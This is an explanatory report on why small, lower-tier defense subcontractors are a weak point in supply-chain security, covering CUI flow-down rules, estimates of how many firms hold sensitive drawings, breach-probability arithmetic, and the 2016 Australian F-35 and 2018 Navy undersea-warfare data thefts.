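# Lower-Tier Subcontractors as the Weak Point in Defense Supply-Chain Security, and the Parallel with AI Developers' Suppliers

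## Who the lower-tier subcontractors are and why attackers want their data

The defense industrial base consists of the companies that design, make or maintain things for a military. In the United States their customer is the Department of Defense, or Pentagon, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025. The Pentagon signs its contracts with prime contractors, or primes, such as Raytheon and Northrop Grumman. Primes seldom build a weapon alone. They hire subcontractors, which hire others in turn, and the industry calls these layers tiers. A lower-tier subcontractor is any supplier two or more contracts away from the Pentagon, such as the maker of a pump or the shop that machines the pump's casing.

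Lower-tier subcontractors need technical data to make parts, and attackers, some of them working for foreign states, have targeted them for it. Attackers took data on the F-35 fighter from an Australian subcontractor in 2016 and data on undersea warfare from a US contractor in 2018. AI developers also depend on outside suppliers for training data, hosting and testing, and some of those suppliers have had breaches, including the data vendor Mercor in 2026. Whether the defense experience applies to AI depends on who holds the sensitive material, why they need it, and how well they can protect it.

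### One drawing and the firms that hold it

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, the Pentagon buys a missile, and one of its many drawings shows a metal housing for a fin actuator, the motor unit that moves a fin. The Pentagon's program office gives the drawing to the prime contractor, which has to keep a copy because its engineers must check that the housing fits the missile body. The prime buys the actuators from a component maker, which needs the drawing to fit its motor and gears inside the housing. The component maker doesn't cut metal, so it sends the drawing on to a machine shop with perhaps twenty employees. The shop needs the full drawing rather than a summary, because its machinist programs the cutting machine from the exact dimensions, tolerances and alloy, and its inspector measures the finished part against the same figures. Four organizations now have the file, and a fifth may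 get it if the shop sends the housings out for plating.

Such a drawing is usually controlled unclassified information (CUI). In its rule adding certification requirements to contracts, the Department of Defense (2025) defines CUI as information that the government, or a company acting on its behalf, creates or possesses, and that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to handle under special controls. CUI is sensitive but not classified, so a shop that handles only CUI doesn't need the government facility clearance required to receive classified information. Companies with that clearance are called cleared contractors. Federal contract information, a broad class of non-public contract material, has lighter rules than CUI.

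Copies also multiply inside each firm. According to Defense and Munitions' *Controlled unclassified information (CUI) in a manufacturing plant*, CUI may end up in the software a manufacturer uses to run its whole business, and manufacturers often ask whether it is still CUI after passing through the programs that turn a design into cutting instructions. Firms may also need the drawing before they have won any work. One commenter on the 2025 rule asked what happens when a vendor must use a CUI drawing to get a quote from a supplier. The Pentagon's printed reply didn't address quotes. If three shops see the drawing when they bid on the housing, the two that lose will have held it as well.

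The legal protection passes down by contract. The Pentagon's safeguarding clause, DFARS 252.204-7012, requires a firm to protect covered defense information, which includes drawings like this one, and to report cyber incidents. The firm must also put the clause into every subcontract whose work involves that information, according to the Department of Defense's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024). This duty is called flow-down, and Defense and Munitions' *Why are your primes asking you about CMMC compliance* gives it as the reason small suppliers keep getting security questions from their customers. Buyers also pass down their own terms. GE Aerospace, the engine maker, has purchase terms that sellers must repeat in their subcontracts with the names of the parties changed. At Pantex, a nuclear weapons plant under the Energy Department rather than the Pentagon,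 a seller must ensure that both its own staff and its lower-tier suppliers take the plant's training on protected information.

So the machine shop's promise to protect the drawing is a promise to the component maker. The Pentagon has no contract with the shop and relies on each buyer, at every tier, to hold its own supplier to the terms.

### How many firms there are, and how many are small

The Pentagon doesn't track subcontractors because it has no contracts with them, so every published total is an estimate. In its 2024 rule, the Department of Defense put the base at over 220,000 companies that handle CUI or federal contract information. A footnote splits the figure into roughly 212,650 primes and 8,300 "known" subcontractors. That is about twenty-five primes for every known subcontractor, so the records probably miss most subcontractors. Bailey Bickley, who heads work with the defense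 industry at a center of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, used a figure of 300,000 in May 2024. She added that the number changes daily with the contracts, according to Burgan, a reporter for the trade outlet MeriTalk.

The most detailed estimate is the one in the 2025 rule, and it is worth seeing how the Department of Defense built it:

- An average of 32,756 companies won Pentagon contracts above the minimum size in fiscal years 2022 to 2024.
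- Officials took off 4,592 that they assumed sell only off-the-shelf goods, which the rule exempts. That leaves 28,164.
- They assumed two bidders for every contract, which gives 56,328.
- They assumed five subcontractors behind every bidder, and so multiplied by six. The result is 337,968 firms, of which they took 229,818, or 68%, to be small.

The figures are less precise than they look, because only the count of contract winners comes from records. A machine shop that appears in ten bids may be counted ten times, and a firm four tiers down may be left out.

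Bickley has given a higher share for small firms than the rule's 68%. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2025 she put it at 80%, according to Defense One's *Small defense firms are tempting targets for nation-state hackers*. The figures differ partly because she was speaking of the defense industrial base as a whole, while the rule covers bidders and their presumed subcontractors, excluding off-the-shelf sellers. The definition of "small" may differ too. Stephen Campbell, an analyst at the security company Team Cymru, also uses a figure of around 80%, but for small and mid-size contractors together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Small Defense Firms Lack Network Data to Stop Nation-State Hackers, Analyst Says*. Bickley's own figure was once lower. The NSA (2024) gave 70% in an article about her center's services, and she repeated it in a talk the same month. The industry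 is unlikely to have changed that much in fifteen months. Together, the figures support only a rough range of two thirds to four fifths.

For theft of drawings, the number of firms that hold CUI matters more than the size of the whole base. The 2025 rule includes a forecast of how many firms would need each certification level. The levels meant for CUI account for 38% of the total, or about 128,000 firms, some 87,000 of them small. The officials assumed that small firms make up 68% of every level, but small firms may be more or less likely than large ones to hold CUI.

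### Why attack a small supplier

Attackers have three separate reasons, and a defense against one can be useless against another.

The simplest reason to target a supplier is that it has the data. Someone who wants to copy a housing can use the machine shop's file as well as the prime contractor's. NSA staff quote the owner of a company that makes critical components with 8 to 32 workers, depending on the production cycle, who feared that somebody would find a back door and steal drawings. The holdings can be surprisingly large. Bickley told the Black Hat audience about a security test at one contractor that took only five minutes to reach a shared store of more than 3 million sensitive files about aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, Defense One reported. A single drawing of a bracket is worth little to a foreign military, but thefts add up, and the Pentagon based its argument in the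 2024 rule on the total loss across the supply chain.

A small supplier can also be a way into a bigger firm. It may have a login to the prime's ordering portal, and its staff exchange attachments with the prime's engineers every week. An attacker who controls the supplier's email can write to those engineers from an address they know, in the middle of a real conversation. Defense One describes smaller contractors as entry points and lists access credentials among what attackers want from them. Even a firm that makes packing crates and holds no CUI can be a useful target if the prime trusts it.

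Attackers may also want to stop or spoil production, which doesn't require stealing secrets. If only one foundry makes a certain casting for a missile and its computers go down, missile production has to wait. George Mason University's April 2026 commentary, *Our Government Contracting Industrial Base Is on the Front Lines*, divides the aims of foreign adversaries into stealing designs and harming production. The Pentagon's list of motives in the 2024 rule includes disrupting manufacturing control systems and corrupting quality assurance. Corrupted quality data could be worse than a stoppage because it is harder to notice.

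Defending against one of these motives can leave the customer more exposed to the other. The usual remedy for dependence on one foundry is to qualify a second, but the second foundry also needs the drawing, so the prime protects its production by putting its data at greater risk. Keeping spare castings in a warehouse protects production without creating another copy of the drawing, but it costs money and does nothing to secure a supplier's email account.

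### Why the defenses are thin

Bickley opened her 2025 talk with a photograph of a defense contractor's headquarters, a cluttered office with mounted animals on the walls and one computer in view. The company makes custom radio equipment that the military uses in remote places, and by her account makes it very well. Its staff think about antennas rather than software flaws published two years ago.

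Lower-tier subcontractors are short of security staff. The George Mason commentary points out that the industry employs people with security skills, but their employers mostly assign them to government customers, and few defend the industry's own lower tiers. A twenty-person shop may have nobody whose job is security, and an owner with money to spend has good commercial reasons to buy a better milling machine instead. Certification also costs money. GAO, the audit office of Congress, cites a Pentagon estimate of about $4 billion a year for the whole certification program in its summary of the 2024 rule, along with a finding that the burden on a substantial number of small firms would be significant.

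Campbell argues that small contractors are less likely to strictly patch their edge devices, the routers, firewalls and remote-access gateways that stand between a company's network and the internet. State-backed groups rely heavily on these devices as a way in. He says small contractors are also less likely to run software that watches individual computers for odd behavior. Even that software can miss an intruder who installs nothing and uses the administrative tools already on the machine. Often the only trace is in the network traffic, which a firm can't search if it keeps no record of it. Campbell works for a security vendor and recommends the sort of network monitoring that security vendors sell, so his argument should be treated with some caution. But other evidence supports it. Geller (2026), in *Manufacturers make patching progress, but identity management still major weakness*, reported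 a study that found misconfigurations widespread among manufacturers, including remote-access software that anyone on the internet could reach. That study covered manufacturing generally, not defense in particular, and it also found that patching had improved.

Nobody further up is well placed to notice what the shop misses. According to the George Mason commentary, large contractors struggle to see into the deeper tiers of their own supply chains. The NSA watches foreign networks, and Bickley told ClearanceJobs that it "rightly" lacks a view of how attackers target domestic companies. A thief could copy the housing drawing from the machine shop without the shop, the component maker, the prime or the Pentagon ever learning of it, so any count of known thefts is a minimum.

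### What thirty copies do to the odds

Weak firms are half of the trouble. The other half is arithmetic, and it would remain if every firm were fairly good.

Suppose that 30 suppliers hold the same file and that each has a 3% chance of a breach in a given year. (Both numbers are invented.) Each firm has a 97% chance of getting through the year safely. If the firms' fortunes are independent, the chance that all 30 do is 0.97 multiplied by itself 30 times, or about 40%. The chance of at least one breach is the remainder:

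1 − 0.97^30 ≈ 60%

The risk of theft looks tolerable to each subcontractor that holds a copy of a file, but the file's owner faces a more than even chance of losing it, because one stolen copy is enough to expose it.

A security program that halved each firm's risk, to 1.5%, would be a considerable achievement across 30 small companies, but it would lower the chance of at least one breach only to about 36%. Cutting the number of firms holding the data to five, without changing each firm's risk, would lower it to about 14%. Doing both would lower it to about 7%.

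The weak assumption is that breaches at different suppliers are independent. Suppliers buy the same firewalls and remote-access software, so one flaw can let attackers into many of them in the same week. The table holds each firm's yearly risk at 3% and varies how much of that risk comes from a flaw in a product they all use. It assumes that an attacker who has the flaw uses it on every firm.

| Firms holding the file | No shared flaw | One percentage point of the 3% is shared | All of the 3% is shared |
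|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60% | 46% | 3% |
| 5 | 14% | 11% | 3% |

*Chance of at least one breach in a year*

Shared software lowers the odds of losing the file because the breaches happen together. But with 30 holders, the average is still 0.9 breached firms a year in every column. In the last column, many years pass without a breach, and then all 30 firms lose everything they have in a single year, including the files of every other weapons program they work on. Having fewer holders also helps less as the shared part grows, and in the last column it doesn't help at all.

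The 3% is also unlikely to stay constant. A flaw that opens thousands of companies justifies far more effort from an attacker than a flaw that opens one. Bickley warned small firms that for a state that can scan and exploit in bulk, "there is no company and no target too small". The formula also fails against an attacker who wants this particular file, because they can try the holders one after another, which makes the weakest holder matter more than the average.

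The prime has the most power to reduce the number of companies that hold the data. During the 2025 rulemaking, one commenter asked the Department of Defense to say in the rule that not every subcontractor has to receive CUI, and that a prime may pass on only the parts of a document that aren't CUI. The department declined, saying that it is up to the prime to determine what a subcontractor needs. The prime may well choose to send less, but it also wants competing quotes and a second source for the casting, and each of those puts the drawing on another company's computers.

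## The thefts of F-35 data in Australia and undersea-warfare data in the United States

### A theft four contracts down

In July 2016 an intruder broke into the network of an Australian aerospace engineering firm with about 50 employees and took about 30 gigabytes of files. The files included data on the F-35 fighter, the P-8 patrol aircraft, the C-130 transport, a kit that turns ordinary bombs into guided ones, and several Australian naval vessels. According to iTnews, an Australian technology outlet, the firm was four subcontracting levels below primes such as Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The machine shop that received the actuator drawing in the earlier example was only two levels below its prime.

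Little is public about the theft, and most of it comes from one investigator, although Australian and American officials both confirmed the theft itself. The ACSC (2017), Australia's national cyber security center, gave it a short case study in its annual threat report and described the victim only as a small company with contracting links to national security projects. Mitchell Clarke, who had worked on the case at the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's signals-intelligence agency, gave the details at a Sydney conference the same week. He called the firm a "mum and dad type business", according to SBS News' *Top secret information about fighter jets, navy ships stolen*. ASD's director had approved the talk, but the Defence Department's F-35 division hadn't known what Clarke would reveal. The next day, the department's press staff asked whether anyone had a recording, according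 to emails BuzzFeed News obtained.

The intruder came in through an internet-facing helpdesk server running outdated software with a flaw about a year old. That server held login details, including an administrator password that the firm used on every machine, which gave the intruder access to the whole network. The intruder then reached the server that checks everyone's logins, cracked some weak passwords, read the email of the chief engineer and two colleagues, and packed up files from the firm's document store. The intruder didn't even need the flaw, because investigators found internet-facing services that still had their factory passwords, according to Zeus News' *Secret F-35, P-8, C-130 data stolen in Australian defence contractor hack*. One person ran all of the firm's IT and had been there for nine months.

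Clarke said that a year-old flaw was not especially out of date, even by government standards, and that his team saw shared administrator passwords "all the time". His team visits organizations after break-ins, so it probably sees more bad practice than it would at an average firm. Still, the intruder needed no rare skill to take data on five kinds of military equipment. Clarke made the same point about how the files were taken out, which was by an ordinary web download.

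### Who noticed, and when

A "partner organisation", which Clarke didn't identify, knew of the intrusion in July 2016, the month it began, but needed until November to complete the legal and regulatory steps that allowed it to tell the Australian authorities. The firm had not discovered the theft, and the intruder was still active on the network when the authorities found out.

The firm didn't believe the investigators, who arrived one morning without credentials. When staff called the two agencies' hotlines to check, the people who answered at both said that nobody was coming and that it was definitely a scam.

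Accounts of the length of the intrusion differ. According to Zeus News, ASD said it learned of the break-in three months after it happened. Westbrook, reporting for Reuters, quotes Clarke as saying the attacker had access for five months. Both may be right, because ASD advises victims to leave an intruder alone while it investigates, and the longer figure may include some of that time. Either way, someone outside the firm knew about the intrusion for most of the period and couldn't say so. Better monitoring at the firm and faster notification would both have helped.

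Investigators were also lucky to learn what was stolen. The intruder had compressed the files on a little-used server, and the command was still in the server's memory months later. It pointed to a folder of about 30 gigabytes. Clarke said his team often finishes a job without knowing what, if anything, an attacker took. In this case, the team never worked out which emails the intruder had read, so the 30 gigabytes are well established but a minimum.

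The firm held approval under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the US rules that control exports of military technology. Clarke said an application usually runs to two or three pages and asks only basic questions about security. He thought the Australian government would have to write more specific security requirements into its contracts. Christopher Pyne, the minister for defense industry, thought it "a stretch" to blame the government for a contractor's poor security, according to *Blaming government for defence contractor's lax cybersecurity 'a stretch'* (2017). Pyne had a point, since the firm ran the server, but governments had designed the short form that allowed a 50-person firm to hold F-35 data.

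### What officials said about secrecy and blame

Pyne told Australian radio that the stolen material was commercial rather than military, and unclassified. Cyber Daily's *Defence responds to cyber attack incident* (2017) reproduced an ACSC statement that also described the data as commercially sensitive but unclassified. The American office that runs the F-35 program agreed that no classified F-35 information had been compromised, according to Breaking Defense's *‘No Classified F-35 Info’ Stolen* (2017). If the officials were right, headlines that called the data "secret" or "top secret" were wrong.

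"Commercial" is also misleading, though, because some of the files were covered by arms-export rules for technology with military uses. One was a diagram of a new navy ship so detailed that a viewer could zoom in and measure the distance from the captain's chair to the navigator's. Breaking Defense pointed out that the F-35 office's answer didn't address sensitive but unclassified data, a large category that may well be useful to an adversary. No official said publicly what a foreign engineer could do with the files.

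Australia didn't blame any state for the theft. Pyne said he didn't know who had done it and that it could have been a state, a non-state group or someone working for another company. Clarke thought a state could be behind it, because the choice of target looked "methodical, slow and deliberate". The intruder had used China Chopper, a remote-control tool popular with Chinese hackers, but any group with a copy can use it, so it is weak evidence of who was responsible. In its threat report, the ACSC warned that state cyber programs go after defense contractors for information that is harder to get from better protected government networks, but it didn't tie this theft to any state program.

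### The theft from a Navy contractor

The American theft was larger, and less is known about some parts of it. According to The Washington Post's *China hacks Navy contractor, secures data on sub warfare*, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into a contractor's computers in January and February 2018. The contractor worked for the Naval Undersea Warfare Center in Newport, Rhode Island, which develops submarines and underwater weapons. The hackers took 614 gigabytes of material, about twenty times the amount stolen in Australia, on a project called Sea Dragon. They also took signals and sensor data, information from submarine radio rooms about cryptographic systems, and the electronic warfare library of the Navy's submarine development unit.

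Sea Dragon belonged to a Pentagon office that adapts existing military technology to new uses. The Pentagon had said only that the project would combine an existing weapon with an existing Navy platform, and had spent or requested more than $300 million for it since late 2015. The Post reported that the stolen material included plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that the Navy wanted for its submarines by 2020. The newspaper withheld some details at the Navy's request.

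American officials, speaking anonymously, told the Post that the hackers worked for the Guangdong branch of China's Ministry of State Security, a civilian spy agency. The Chinese embassy told Reuters that it knew nothing of the matter and that China opposes all cyberattacks, according to *Chinese hackers steal sensitive data from U.S. Navy contractor, report says*. The Navy's spokesman refused to discuss details. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Compromise of a U.S. Navy contractor* (2018), an entry in its list of state-backed incidents, records China as the suspected sponsor and the US government's reaction as unknown. The officials' attribution is more specific than anything Australia offered, but the public has no evidence to check it against.

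Fred Plan, an analyst at the security company FireEye, told the defense-technology outlet C4ISRNET that a 2015 agreement between the American and Chinese presidents had made defense contractors a bigger target for such thefts. The presidents agreed to limit hacking for commercial gain, but both countries regard spying on military technology as outside the agreement.

### Whether the Navy contractor was small

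Sean Berg, an executive at the security company Forcepoint, used the Newport theft as an example of the danger of weak suppliers in AFCEA's *Contractors Are a Bull's-Eye for Hackers*. He argued that attackers now concentrate on second- and third-tier suppliers and advised those suppliers on preventing "another Sea Dragon", but he gave no evidence that the victim was such a supplier. His account of the break-in also differs from the Post's. Berg wrote that the hackers used the login of someone at the Newport center to reach data on the center's own network, whereas officials cited by the Post said the data was on the contractor's network.

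Officials never identified the contractor, and nobody has reported how many people it employed. The little that is known about its tier weighs against Berg's reading. Miller Politics' *Chinese Hackers Breach U.S. Navy Contractors*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report, describes a company under contract with the Newport center. Taken literally, that would make the company a prime contractor, because it contracted directly with the Navy. But reporters use such phrases loosely, and the Post wrote only that the contractor "works for" the center.

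The contractor's tier is uncertain, and its size is unknown. Even if it was a prime contractor, it could have been small. Christopher Peters, a consultant to small manufacturers, told the Senate in 2019 that he knew of small machine shops with multimillion-dollar contracts directly with the government.

The two thefts support different claims. The Australian theft is good evidence that a small firm several contracts down the supply chain can hold data that a state would want to steal, and that such a firm may be easy to break into, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The American theft is useful for what it revealed about unclassified networks, which applies to contractors of every size, so it shouldn't count as evidence about lower-tier subcontractors in particular.

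### How unclassified files add up

The officials who spoke to the Post said the stolen material was on the contractor's unclassified network but would count as classified "when aggregated". This is the aggregation problem, where a set of files can reveal something that no single file in it reveals.

Sonar gives a simple illustration. A passive sonar only listens, and it can detect a submarine as long as the sound lost on the way stays within a budget, measured in decibels:

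allowed loss = submarine's noise − background noise + array gain − detection threshold

A foreign navy can measure the first two terms using its own submarines in its own waters. The other two depend on the listener's equipment. Array gain is the sonar's advantage from combining many underwater microphones, and the detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out from the remaining noise before the system reports it. In an invented example, a hardware manual gives the array gain as 20 decibels and a software test report gives the threshold as 5. If the submarine's level is 130 and the background is 65, the sound can lose 80 decibels on its way to the sonar and still be detected. If sound spreads out evenly in all directions, the loss is 20 times the base-10 logarithm of the distance in meters, so the sonar can detect the submarine at up to 10 kilometers.

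A thief who has only the manual must guess the threshold. If it could lie anywhere from −5 to 15 decibels, the detection range could be anywhere from about 3 to 32 kilometers, which is too wide an estimate to be of much use to a submarine captain. The test report alone is no more useful. Neither document contains the detection range, and a clerk who reviewed them separately could reasonably leave both unclassified.

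The Newport case raised this kind of concern. James Stavridis, a retired admiral and former NATO commander, told the Post that the signals and sensor data could help China work out the distance at which American forces would detect its submarines.

The obvious remedy is to keep the files at separate firms, which works well when few firms hold each file and poorly when many do. Using the earlier invented figure of a 3% chance of a breach per firm per year, and assuming breaches are independent, a thief has a 3% chance of getting both the manual and the test report in a year if one firm holds both. If two firms hold one each, the chance falls to 0.03 × 0.03, or about 0.1%. But if 30 firms hold the manual and another 30 hold the test report, it rises to about 36%, because each document has a 60% chance of being stolen. The thief can also keep the manual and wait years for the report. Even with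 just two firms, the chance of having both after ten years is about 7%.

After the Newport theft, Rob Wittman, who chaired the House subcommittee on sea power, told C4ISRNET that adversaries were piecing together stolen scraps of unclassified information to learn about Navy capabilities, so protecting single pieces mattered as much as protecting whole batches. If he was right, the harm from a theft depends largely on what else the thief has collected, which no single contractor can see.

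A small supplier can also accumulate data on many weapons without anyone intending it. The Australian firm held data on three aircraft, a bomb kit and several ships. Each customer could know what it had sent the firm, but not necessarily what the others had sent. William LaPlante, a former head of Air Force procurement, told the Senate that much of what contractors write had never been classified, and that manuals and technical memos can show how American forces train and fight. He recalled seeing what looked like an F-35 with a second engine in the Chinese section of a Dubai air show. He acknowledged that the insides might not match, and the resemblance alone can't establish which theft, if any, supplied the design.

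Someone who wants to steal a design or stop its production can use public records to find suppliers to target. Peters told the same hearing that the Pentagon publishes its contract data after 90 days, and that companies compile the data and sell it in 37 countries. He said he could use it to find the suppliers of parts for any aircraft, ship or land vehicle.

### The Navy's review

In October 2018 the Secretary of the Navy ordered a review of the service's cybersecurity after several significant losses of classified and sensitive information. A four-member panel conducted 85 interviews and 31 site visits. *Cybersecurity Readiness Review* (Bayer, O'Connor and colleagues, 2019) concluded that the Navy was preparing for a future shooting war while losing a cyber war already under way. Federal News Network quoted its statement that the defense industry "continues to hemorrhage critical data".

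The Navy had relied on contractors to report their own breaches, as the safeguarding clause requires, and Bayer and colleagues concluded that this after-the-fact system had "demonstrably failed". The Australian theft shows that such a system can fail when a firm doesn't notice an intruder. The firm learned of the breach from strangers, whom it took for fraudsters.

Bayer and colleagues blamed the Navy as well as industry. They wrote that the Navy hadn't treated contractors as partners or told them enough about the threat. When officials learned of a loss, they often classified the information so highly that they could hardly share it. The Navy also hadn't properly worked out which information it most needed to protect. That failure makes aggregation harder to prevent, because somebody has to know that the manual and the test report are dangerous together before anyone can keep them apart.

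The review has limits as evidence. The panel judged from interviews, rather than a count, that only a very small subset of incidents was known and that even fewer had been fully investigated. It didn't investigate particular incidents, so the review doesn't help identify the Newport contractor. The panel also didn't single out small firms. It found that attackers had breached "key" companies, both prime contractors and their suppliers.

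### The Senate asks who is down there

The Secretary released the review on 12 March 2019. Two weeks later, a Senate subcommittee on cybersecurity held a public hearing about contractors. The Senate Armed Services Committee's *The Cybersecurity Responsibilities of the Defense Industrial Base* (2020) contains the full record. The subcommittee's chairman, Mike Rounds, opened with the Newport theft and said that news of it had "shocked" the Pentagon into action. Much of the discussion concerned small subcontractors. The senators had good reasons to worry about them, but the Newport theft, which had prompted the hearing, may not have involved one.

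Joe Manchin, the senior Democrat, asked why primes weren't responsible for the security of all the subcontractors under them. LaPlante answered that many primes had surprisingly uneven knowledge of who those firms were. Peters gave the example of the Chinook helicopter's main shaft, which was made by 23 contractors, and said a prime would know its immediate supplier but not the third, fourth or fifth tier. Jim Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had earlier told C4ISRNET that one large contractor can have as many as 13,000 partners, far too many to audit.

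Part of the reason is commercial, because a company's list of suppliers is valuable. A customer who sees it may deal with the suppliers directly next time, or bid against the company with their help. Another part is legal. John Luddy, of the Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, explained that a contractor has a contract with its own subcontractors but not with theirs. Some firms may also lie. Michael MacKay, chief technology officer of Progeny Systems, a Navy contractor with just under 500 employees, described giving a supplier a document so that it could make a part. He could ask who else would see the document, but the supplier could promise one thing and then pass it to a cheaper shop without telling him.

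Manchin called the situation "absolutely unbelievable" and thought the country seemed to be protecting a business model more than its own security. He wanted to hold every company in the supply chain to one standard and make the prime contractor responsible for compliance.

On paper, flow-down already did much of that, but a firm is unlikely to follow a clause it never reads, whoever is legally answerable. Peters said that small manufacturers don't always read the terms they receive, and he had seen some terms that still included provisions about the year-2000 computer bug. Defense One's *Supply chain security* reports that in an industry survey he helped write up, fewer than 60% of the small and medium-sized contractors who responded had read the Pentagon's contract rules on security, and nearly half of those who had read them found them hard to understand.

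LaPlante supported Manchin by comparing security to quality control. When a missile failed because of a part from a "mom and pop shop" deep in the supply chain, he had held the prime accountable, and he saw no reason to treat security differently. Rounds objected that by then it would be too late. The hearing didn't explore another difference. Engineers can trace a missile failure back to the shop that made the bad part, but the theft of a drawing doesn't affect how the part works. The prime can be held accountable only for a theft that somebody detects, so the threat of punishment is weakest at the firms with the poorest monitoring.

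Rounds suggested bypassing the prime contractors by having suppliers at every tier register with the Pentagon, meet a set standard and accept audits. No company would then have to show its supplier list to a competitor. LaPlante thought this could work if someone monitored the register constantly, because an approved firm might change owners overnight. Luddy was doubtful because the Pentagon had few people to do the audits.

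He also saw a drawback in judging bidders by their security, as some officials wanted to do. Companies, at least at the higher tiers, were sharing details of attacks with one another, and he feared they would stop if admitting an attack could lose them a contract. Peters said small manufacturers already feared reprisal if they complained to the Pentagon. He had collected a long list of their grievances for the hearing by promising them anonymity.

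## Russia's campaign against cleared contractors, and how often the small firm is the way in

### Two years of Russian intrusions

On 16 February 2022, eight days before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) warned that hackers working for the Russian state had been targeting cleared contractors since at least January 2020. Their joint advisory, *Russian State-Sponsored Cyber Actors Target Cleared Defense Contractor Networks* (2022), concerns companies that work for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies on missiles, aircraft, combat systems, surveillance and software.

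The hackers kept their access to several companies' networks, in some cases for at least six months, and repeatedly copied emails and documents. In one 2021 breach, they took hundreds of documents about a company's products, its relationships with other countries, and its internal personnel and legal matters. The stolen information was unclassified, though some was proprietary or export-controlled. Cleared contractors keep classified work on separate systems, and the hackers concentrated on Microsoft 365, the commercial email and office service that many companies use for everything else.

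The agencies believed the documents gave significant insight into American weapons timelines, vehicle specifications and plans for communications networks. An adversary could use such material to adjust its military plans, speed up its own weapons development, learn what the United States intended, or find people to recruit as spies. These are inferences, and the agencies didn't describe a case in which Russia had done any of these things.

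The advisory says the hackers targeted "both large and small" contractors and subcontractors, with varying levels of security. It doesn't give the number of victims or break them down by size or tier. The precautions it puts first are basic, such as strong passwords and a second proof of identity at login. This suggests that the hackers often relied on ordinary weaknesses, which large companies have too.

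The advisory also covers only cleared contractors, which are not typical of the industry. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026) reports more than 12,500 cleared facilities, and one company can have several. The Pentagon expects about 128,000 firms to need certification for CUI, so probably no more than a tenth of the firms that hold CUI are cleared. The warning may not cover a machine shop that handles only CUI.

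Russian hackers are still targeting defense firms. In October 2026 the security company Symantec reported that a group linked to Russian military intelligence had broken into a naval shipbuilder and a maker of military aircraft engines (Starks, 2026, *Russian GRU hackers hit NATO shipbuilder, aircraft engine maker, law enforcement agency*). An employee of the shipbuilder had opened a malicious email attachment in July, and Symantec still saw activity from the campaign in late September. It couldn't establish whether the hackers had stolen anything sensitive (Antoniuk, 2026, *Defense contractors in two NATO allies hacked in recent Russia-linked campaign*). Symantec didn't name the victims or give their sizes, but companies that build warships are rarely very small.

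### Three meanings of "weak point"

People who call small suppliers the weak point may mean that small firms are easier to break into than large ones, that thieves get most of their stolen data from small firms, or that attackers usually reach large firms through small ones. All three could be true, but evidence for one isn't evidence for the others.

George Mason University published a fairly careful version of this claim in its April 2026 commentary, which argued that primes and large manufacturers "remain key targets" but that the greatest risk lies in the more permeable parts of the supply chain: component makers, small software vendors, data firms and newcomers to the industry. This allows for many attacks on primes, but it still ranks the risks, and supporting that ranking requires comparing large and small firms.

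### Studies of small contractors' exposed systems

The most detailed public study of small contractors' defenses comes from the security company BlueVoyant. In 2021 it examined 300 small and medium-sized defense contractors from the outside, using third-party data and its own research. More than half had unsecured ports (the channels through which a computer accepts connections) that left them open to ransomware. BlueVoyant rated 48% as high risk because of severe weaknesses such as outdated software. About 7% had been compromised in some way, according to FedScoop's *Industry matters when assessing cyber risk to the defense industrial base*.

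If the 7% is right, 21 of the 300 firms had been breached. But the figure covers only what BlueVoyant could see at the time, so it isn't a yearly rate. It also doesn't separate a criminal's malware from the theft of a weapon drawing. An outside scan can find an open port without showing whether anything sensitive lies behind it. It can also miss an intruder who uses a stolen password.

BlueVoyant found that a firm's line of business predicted its risk better than its size did. Manufacturers and research and development firms were the most exposed, although smaller firms did worse than larger ones within each industry. BlueVoyant's *Defense Industry Supply Chain & Security* reports network weaknesses at all of the "large" research firms and signs of targeting at 66% of them. FedScoop described the whole sample as small and medium-sized, so "large" probably means large for that group, not the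 giants of the industry. BlueVoyant didn't run the same tests on prime contractors, so its study can't establish that small firms do worse than primes.

Black Kite, another security company, assessed the top contractors in 2022. It judged 32% of them vulnerable to ransomware and found that 72% had at least one leaked login in the previous 90 days, Security Magazine reported. The difference between Black Kite's 32% and BlueVoyant's "more than half" doesn't establish that small firms are more exposed, because the two companies defined "vulnerable" differently.

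The figure for leaked logins is also hard to interpret because it counts firms with any leak at all, which makes large firms look careless. If each employee has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking a login in 90 days, a firm with 20 employees has a 0.2% chance of at least one leak and a firm with 20,000 has an 86% chance, even though their staff are equally careful.

Both companies also have a commercial interest in alarming results. BlueVoyant, for example, recommended that contractors buy continuous monitoring, which it sells. Its scans could still be accurate, and Clarke's account of shared administrator passwords at the firms he visited in Australia is consistent with them. The studies are reasonable evidence that many small contractors have weak defenses, but they don't reliably show how much weaker those defenses are than a prime's.

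### Attacks that go through a supplier

Since mid-2024, Mandiant, a security company that Google owns, has responded to break-ins at aerospace and defense companies by a group it links to Iran. *Frontline Intelligence* (El-Banna, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group's real targets often had stronger defenses than their suppliers and other partners. The group stole logins from those partners and used them to enter the targets through the remote-access services the targets provide to outsiders.

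This is direct evidence that a state-linked group goes around a strong defense through a weaker company. The same group also sent deceptive emails straight to its targets' employees, often with fake job offers, and El-Banna and colleagues don't say how often it used each method. The weaker company also isn't necessarily a small parts maker, since some of the partners were service providers, which can be large.

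Google's threat analysts published a wider review of the defense industry in February 2026. They named four main themes, The Hacker News (2026) reported:

- attacks on organizations whose technology is in use in the war in Ukraine
- approaches to employees, including through fake recruitment
- Chinese groups' use of routers, firewalls and similar devices as a way in
- the risk to the supply chain from breaches of manufacturers

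Only the last is mainly about suppliers, and part of that concern is ransomware, which threatens production more than secrets. Ransomware gangs have targeted manufacturing more than any other sector for several years, according to Kovacs. Google said in its own summary that such attacks threaten the industry's ability to increase production quickly. Kauffman (2026), reporting on an interview with a Mandiant analyst, described risk moving outward from the largest firms.

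These reports are less independent than they look, because all of them trace back to Google and Mandiant, which sell threat intelligence and help after a breach. They have seen far more intrusions than most outsiders, but what they see depends on who hires them and whose systems they can observe. A twenty-person shop is unlikely to hire Mandiant, so their case files may well include too few small victims.

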